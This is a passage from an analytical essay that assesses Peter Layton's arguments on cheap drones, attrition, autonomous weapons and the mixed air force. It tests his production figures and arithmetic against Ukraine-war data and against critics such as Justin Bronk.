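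Layton next argues that soldiers use indirect fire to serve their country's strategy, and will not want to waste robots on tasks that bring no military success. This reluctance protects civilians only when killing them is not part of the strategy. Layton conceded this in the same article when he wrote that Russia was already using robots to attack hospitals. His case for cheap robots also weakens the argument, because a commander with thousands of cheap drones can waste some and need not choose targets as carefully as one with a few expensive missiles.

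He adds that the overwhelming majority of battlefield robots will be unarmed, but production in Ukraine suggests otherwise. By the figure he gave in Canberra, the country makes five million FPV drones a year, and these are mainly weapons. Even if he were right, unarmed drones find targets for armed ones, and the number of unarmed drones doesn't affect how an armed one behaves.

Layton accepted both the argument that robots might obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers and the critics' objection that programmers cannot foresee every situation. He appears to have gone further in a later seminar, judging by the Australian Institute of International Affairs' student-written summary, *Artificial Intelligence in Modern Warfare*. There he warned that autonomous weapons could mistake civilians for combatants, and that it might be unclear whether to blame the developer, the programmer,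 the commander or the state. He called for binding treaties and for people to remain either "in the loop", approving each attack, or "on the loop", supervising and able to stop it.

Under the second arrangement, the supervisor will often be unable to stop an attack if the army added autonomy because it expected to lose the signal.

McAuliffe (2026) makes the opposing case in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. She does not think the fully autonomous battlefield has arrived, but considers one with hundreds or thousands of autonomous drones plausible within a few years. She worries that the pressure to deploy them will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and civilian safety. The 2023 article relied on military incentives to keep robots under control, whereas McAuliffe sees those incentives as the danger. Her case is the stronger one so far, because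 jamming and the shortage of soldiers both give armies a reason to take people out of the decision.

### The octopus model

After his Canberra talk in March 2026, Layton suggested the octopus as a model for organising a mixed force. He said that about a third of the animal's brainpower is central and gives broad direction. The rest is spread among its eight limbs, which can act independently within that direction. A severed limb keeps working for a while, and the octopus grows another.

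Layton applied the idea to whole branches of an air force. When India lost crewed aircraft on the first day of its 2025 clash with Pakistan, it held back the rest and relied on rockets, missiles and drones. The crewed aircraft returned once India had dealt with the problem. Layton says Russia and Ukraine lost the crewed "tentacle" early and grew the others.

Commanders of such a force would have to do more of their thinking in advance. In Layton's 2021 scheme, software proposed targets and the commander approved them. Here the commander would instead set the purpose, the limits and the conditions for stopping, then leave much of the rest to the limbs. This is familiar when each limb is a unit with its own officers, who can still refuse a bad target. Layton did not say how far he would extend it to machines. The commander's instructions to them would have to settle in advance much of what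 an officer now judges on the spot.

Ukraine already has something of this structure, with units that find and adapt much of their own technology. RUSI found that this independence makes it hard to collect reliable data, and stressed the need for a strong authority to connect the systems. A working octopus would therefore need a centre that sets strict rules for how its limbs share information, even if it gives them more freedom in how they fight. The centre would also need a way to recall them. A limb that carries on after losing contact is an advantage under jamming, but it could attack after a ceasefire, or after civilians have moved into the area it was told to search.

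## Attrition, cheap mass and the mixed air force

Layton's case for a heterogeneous, or mixed, air force depends on how quickly it can replace its losses. In Canberra, he contrasted this force with a "homogeneous" one, in which almost everything that matters is a crewed aircraft or supports one.

Layton argues that a long war between great powers steadily destroys aircraft, and that factories cannot replace modern crewed aircraft before the war ends. An air force built on them therefore shrinks until it has little effect. Because factories can replace rockets, missiles and drones in time, he thinks an air force that expects a long war should put much of its fighting power into those weapons. Layton says this would give it resilience, because it could recover quickly from losses, and scalability, because it could grow during the war. It would also gain mass, the ability to use hundreds or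 thousands of weapons at once, which is called "affordable mass" because low unit cost makes such numbers possible.

### From the Donbas to the factory

Layton (2017), in *Other peoples’ air power*, examined the 2014 fighting in the Donbas. Russia gave its proxies there shoulder-fired missiles and briefly moved radar-guided launchers across the border. These weapons shot down ten Ukrainian military helicopters and eight other military aircraft, as well as the Malaysian airliner MH17. By the end of August, Russia controlled the air over the battlefield with almost no help from fighters. It then exploited that control with some 14 types of drone, mostly by using them to find targets for artillery.

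In his 2025 RUSI Journal article, Layton widened the subject to China, Iran, Hamas, the Houthis and Russia. He argued that these diverse users of air power have dissimilar technology and together disrupt established ideas. He published the industrial version of the argument in the United States before the embargo on the article's free manuscript ended on 23 July 2026.

### The arithmetic of replacement

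Layton imagines a force of 100 aircraft that loses 2 per cent of its strength a day, a rate he considers mild by the standards of the Second World War. After 35 days, about 49 aircraft would be left (100 × 0.98³⁵). Keeping the force at 100 would require two new aircraft a day, or about 60 a month, while the production line for the American F-35, the fastest he found, delivers 13 a month.

He writes that four such lines would sustain the force, but 60 divided by 13 is 4.6, so it would take five. With four lines, the force would settle at about 87 aircraft, where losses equal deliveries. He may have used the losses of the shrinking force, about 43 a month, and rounded up to four lines.

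That slip does not weaken his argument, but his next number is misleading. He says that the average American loss rate of the Second World War would require more than 75 lines. He seems to have divided 1,000 aircraft a month by 13. The United States lost those aircraft from a vastly larger force, and a force of 100 aircraft could not lose 1,000 a month.

The result depends far more on the 2 per cent daily loss rate. At 0.43 per cent a day, one F-35 production line could replace the losses of a 100-aircraft force, provided it supplied nobody else. A fleet of 1,000 losing 2 per cent a day would need about 46 lines. Real commanders would also fly less or stay further from the enemy long before half their aircraft were gone, as Russia and Ukraine both did in 2022. This preserves aircraft but reduces what they can achieve.

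Layton's evidence on factories is stronger. In the Second World War, new airframe plants took an average of 31 months to reach full production, and engine plants took 23. Modern aircraft are more complicated. Layton told his Canberra audience that a single F-35 takes 18 months to build and a Eurofighter Typhoon about three years. Combat pilots also need years of training, whereas a Ukrainian course for FPV drone pilots lasts about five weeks.

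### The raids of May and June 2025

Layton's main example of the mixed force is the Russian raid on the night of 24–25 May 2025. Russia launched nine Iskander ballistic missiles, 60 cruise and other guided missiles, and 298 attack and decoy drones. Drones made up about four-fifths of the total. Bombers launched some of the missiles, but Layton points out that no crewed aircraft entered Ukrainian airspace. The drones and Iskanders also didn't need air bases, only small launchers that Russia could scatter widely.

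Ukraine's truck-launched attack on Russian bomber bases in early June showed how vulnerable crewed aircraft are on the ground. It destroyed or badly damaged roughly one aircraft for every six drones, and these losses equalled about ten months of Russia's combat aircraft production. But the strike did not end Russia's cruise-missile campaign. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* counts 74 cruise missiles in October 2025, up from 42 a year earlier. Ships and ground launchers fired some of them, but Russia evidently had enough bombers left to continue the campaign.

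The other air wars of 2025 that Layton discusses involved a wider range of drone users, but they do not settle the question of attrition. The Houthis have no air force. India and Pakistan exchanged more than 100 long-range air-to-air missiles in one engagement while their crewed aircraft stayed over their own territory. Israel lost no crewed aircraft over Iran and destroyed some 80 of the 100 surface-to-air missile systems in the areas it attacked. Layton stresses that drones flew about 70 per cent of the hours in that offensive. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, cites the same war as proof of what traditional fast jets can do once drones and special forces have helped them enter defended airspace. The India–Pakistan clash and the Iran war were both too short to test whether an air force can replace its losses.

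### How much Russia builds

Layton has published two sets of figures for Russia's monthly output.

| Weapon | Late 2024 (journal article) | Mid-2025 (Canberra talk) |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | about 2 | about 2 |
| Ballistic missiles | about 50 | about 70 |
| Cruise missiles | 100 | 60 |
| Shahed-type drones | 500 | 7,100 |
| FPV drones | over 300,000 | over 170,000 |

Layton's Shahed figures imply that production rose fourteenfold in less than a year. Launches rose much less, from about 1,900 in October 2024 to 5,300 in October 2025 by CSIS's count. Russia could not have kept up 1,900 launches a month while building only 500 drones a month, so the earlier production figure is almost certainly too low. Layton's footnote for these figures lists studies by RUSI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, but the 500 may be out of date or cover only one model. Defence Blog's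 *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* gives the same number, from Ukrainian intelligence, for Russia's use of just the Garpiya, a similar drone with Chinese parts.

Layton gave no source for the 7,100, and later in the talk he said 7,500. The much lower figure in his visual guide matches the capacity, excluding decoys, that Ukrainian intelligence reported in September 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia can produce up to 2,700 Shahed-type drones per month, intelligence says*. Sky News' *Russian 'suicide drone' launches quadruple this year* reports that a month earlier Ukrainian intelligence had estimated that Russia planned to build 79,000 Shahed-type drones that year, or about 6,600 a month. So 7,100 is believable as a plan or as a total that includes decoys, but not as a count of armed drones. Launches are a safer guide, and in late 2025 they ran at a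 little over 5,000 a month. By summer 2026 Russia was building more than 6,000 one-way attack drones a month, according to RUSI's *Four Years On*.

The higher FPV figure is the weakest in the table because it comes from the January 2024 website report. The missile figures deserve more attention than Layton gives them. Russia builds ballistic and cruise missiles by the dozen, so their production numbers are closer to those of aircraft than of drones. Layton accepts that some modern missiles are too complicated and slow to build for his model. He also told the Canberra audience that the United States needed seven or eight years to refill the missile stocks it took from NATO for Israel in 1973. Factories can therefore replace drones and simple missiles in a long war, but not every uncrewed system on his list.

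Layton says Russia has simplified the Shahed to try to cut its price from $375,000 to about $50,000, and that a Gerbera decoy costs about a tenth as much as an attack drone. Most of these drones fail to hit anything. In December 2025, Russia launched 5,131 and scored 886 hits, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. That is nearly six launches per hit, which would cost about $290,000 if every drone cost $50,000, and less if the cheaper decoys are priced separately. A drone that misses may still help Russia if it is shot down with an interceptor missile, which can cost several hundred thousand dollars. CSIS (2025) found that Russia often accepted losses of more than 75 per cent to wear down the defences.

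### The 20-40-40 mix

Layton adapts a British Army plan for the make-up of the air force. The army wants 20 per cent of its combat capability to come from conventional equipment such as tanks and artillery, 40 per cent from expendable systems and 40 per cent from reusable ones. In Layton's version, crewed aircraft replace the tanks, rockets and missiles are the expendable systems, and drones are the reusable ones.

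He presents the numbers as a way of thinking and leaves the exact balance to later analysis. That analysis is needed because he does not say how to measure "combat power". If it is measured by number of weapons, Russia's crewed aircraft already make up far less than 20 per cent. The war in Ukraine also offers little support for a large reusable share, since the drones he cites most often, FPVs and Shaheds, destroy themselves when they attack. His article in The Strategist is clearer on this point because it names surveillance and electronic warfare drones as the reusable ones. Israel's drones over Iran are better evidence for the reusable part of the mix than anything in Ukraine.

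Layton's plan would also have Western air forces buy fewer costly drones, such as those designed to fly alongside fighters, at an estimated $35 million each, and a larger number of simple ones made from local parts. He admits that simple weapons will be less reliable and that many will be lost. In Canberra he added that the force must keep innovating or fall behind. Ukraine finds this hard because Russia can draw on China, the world's largest manufacturer.

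Layton estimates that it takes five or six years after a decision to reach mass production, and says companies will not build spare factories unless someone pays them. He suggests preparing dormant factories in peacetime, as Britain did in the 1930s. An air force would then have to pay for idle buildings and reserve staff out of the budget that now buys aircraft.

### Reuse, payload and glide bombs

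Comparing drones and crewed jets by number alone understates the value of the jets, because a jet carries far more than a drone and can attack again the next day. Layton replies that a long war uses up jets too, and that "production rates make up this difference". Whether they do depends on how many attacks a jet makes before the enemy destroys it.

Russian aircraft can release glide bombs, which have wings and satellite guidance, from well behind their own lines. *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine* (Zanier and Anderson, 2026) estimates that Russia's conversion kit costs around $20,000 and that Russia released about 3,500 of the bombs a month in early 2025. If each weighed 500 kilograms, a common size, that is 1,750 tonnes a month. The 886 drone hits of December 2025 would have delivered about 80 tonnes even if every drone had carried the Shahed's newer 90-kilogram warhead.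 The comparison is rough because a bomb's weight includes its casing, jamming sends many bombs astray, and drones reach cities that glide bombs cannot. But these caveats don't account for a gap of more than twenty to one.

Su-34 strike aircraft drop most of these bombs and often carry four each, which implies about 875 sorties a month. If 2 per cent of sorties ended in a loss, Russia would lose 17 or 18 aircraft a month while building two. It has bombed on a large scale since autumn 2023, so its real losses must be far lower. A cheap weapon with enough range can therefore keep crewed aircraft useful in a long war. Layton includes glide bombs in his model for this reason, and says they supply the explosive weight that smaller weapons lack.

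Bronk draws a stronger conclusion from the same facts. In his 2025 RUSI article he argued, much as Molloy does, that Ukraine came to depend on drones largely because it was short of other means. Ukraine's drones also attack an army that minefields, artillery and missiles have already slowed and scattered. Bronk thinks Russia has the best defences against drones in the world, so a NATO that relied on drones would be fighting Russia where it is strong. He would use drones mainly to exhaust air defences so that artillery and aircraft could get through. Jets could then drop ordinary guided bombs, costing $20,000 to $30,000 each, on almost any target.

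A questioner in Canberra similarly asked whether people were mistaking the prevalence of drones for effectiveness. Layton answered that a country of 40 million had held off one of 130 million for more than three years. He conceded that foreign help had contributed, but he did not separate the effect of drones from that of artillery and mines. He was more persuasive on whether lasers and electromagnetic weapons would make drones obsolete. He said such weapons have been "the next big thing since at least 1955" and, when they arrive, will be an even greater threat to crewed aircraft than to drones.

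Events since then have supported both men's arguments. Layton thought an air force that had lost its aircraft was unlikely to recover during a war. Ukraine's has recovered, but with F-16s and Mirages from other countries, and a great power fighting another could not count on being given aircraft. Bronk reports in RUSI's 2026 update that the F-16s have shot down well over 2,500 Geran and Gerbera drones, and that this uses up flying hours and missiles faster than Ukraine can sustain. This is another form of Layton's attrition problem. Bronk also describes how Ukraine's long-range drones have spread Russia's air defences thin, which gives Ukrainian fighters more chances to attack hardened targets with glide bombs. Both men would expect drones and jets to make each other more effective in this way, but Bronk would first buy the means to break Russian air defences, while Layton would first buy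 weapons that a country can still build in the third year of a war.

### The limits of fast innovation

Layton contrasts the three-month cycle for drones in Ukraine with a major F-35 upgrade that is running at least five years late. The contrast is real, but it compares small changes to simple machines with a large change to a very complex one. Some of Ukraine's successes also took longer than three months. Its Sting interceptor, a cheap drone for ramming Shaheds, was tested seven months before Ukraine recorded its first interceptor kill in May 2025, according to RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*.

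In that article, published on 25 November 2026, Tollast writes that Ukraine then put much of its effort into improving interceptors that could catch propeller-driven drones, while Russia was preparing jet-powered weapons that those interceptors were unlikely to catch. Ukrainian analysts saw the change coming in early 2025, but nobody acted on their warnings. Tollast traces the jets to years of military-industrial strategy and concludes that rapid changes to existing designs cannot replace engineering skills that take years to build.

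Hoffmann (2026), in *Cheap, Fast, and Mass-Produced*, describes Russia's jet drones as a new tier between slow drones and expensive cruise missiles. Ukrainian intelligence says in Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* that Russia builds 3,000 of them a month. The Geran-4 uses a Chinese engine. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, puts Ukraine's interception rate against the jets in early summer at 50–60 per cent, well below the rate it had reached by late November.

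The jets support Layton's belief in cheap mass and his warning about Chinese industry, but they are evidence against his claim that simple designs and short cycles are enough. Although Ukraine could adapt quickly once the jets arrived, it was exposed to them for months before it did.

### What to hit

In his Kyiv Independent op-ed, Layton sorted Ukraine's options for using thousands of long-range weapons by the level of war each would affect. Ukraine could cut supplies to Russian troops at moments of pressure, such as during a Ukrainian offensive. It could shorten the war by hitting arms factories, though Russia might repair them. Or it could cripple industries that Russia would struggle to replace, which would weaken Russia even after the war.

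Layton rejected attacks meant to make ordinary life unbearable, an approach he traced to 1920s theories and considered doubtful and possibly illegal. He preferred the model of NATO's Kosovo campaign, which struck infrastructure with both civilian and military uses and property belonging to the ruling elite. He admitted that Ukraine would find such a campaign difficult and would also need cyber operations, diplomacy and tighter sanctions. Another weakness in the comparison is that NATO was a far stronger alliance bombing a small country from crewed aircraft.

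Layton also assumed that Russia's size largely protected its refineries, factories and air bases from regular attack. Dickinson (2026), in *Ukrainian long-range drones are turning Russia’s size into a weakness*, argues the opposite, and recent attacks support his view. Ukraine hit Russian oil infrastructure more than 140 times in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Kuragina (2026), in *Peklo to Palyanytsia*, describes several cruise missiles and jet-powered "missile-drones" that Ukraine has since added to the weapons Layton listed.

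Oil installations are much better targets for cheap drones than bridges or concrete bunkers. Bronk writes in RUSI's update that they are widespread, highly flammable and hard to protect, so a handful of small warheads can do serious damage even when Russia stops most of a wave. Plichta, who studied Ukraine's one-way attack drones up to January 2025, likewise found that they did Russia severe harm even though they were vulnerable to air defence. The campaign comes closest to Layton's option of damaging the national economy. Like the Kosovo campaign, it focuses on infrastructure that serves both civilians and soldiers, but Ukraine has concentrated on refineries and terminals rather than the property of Russia's elite.
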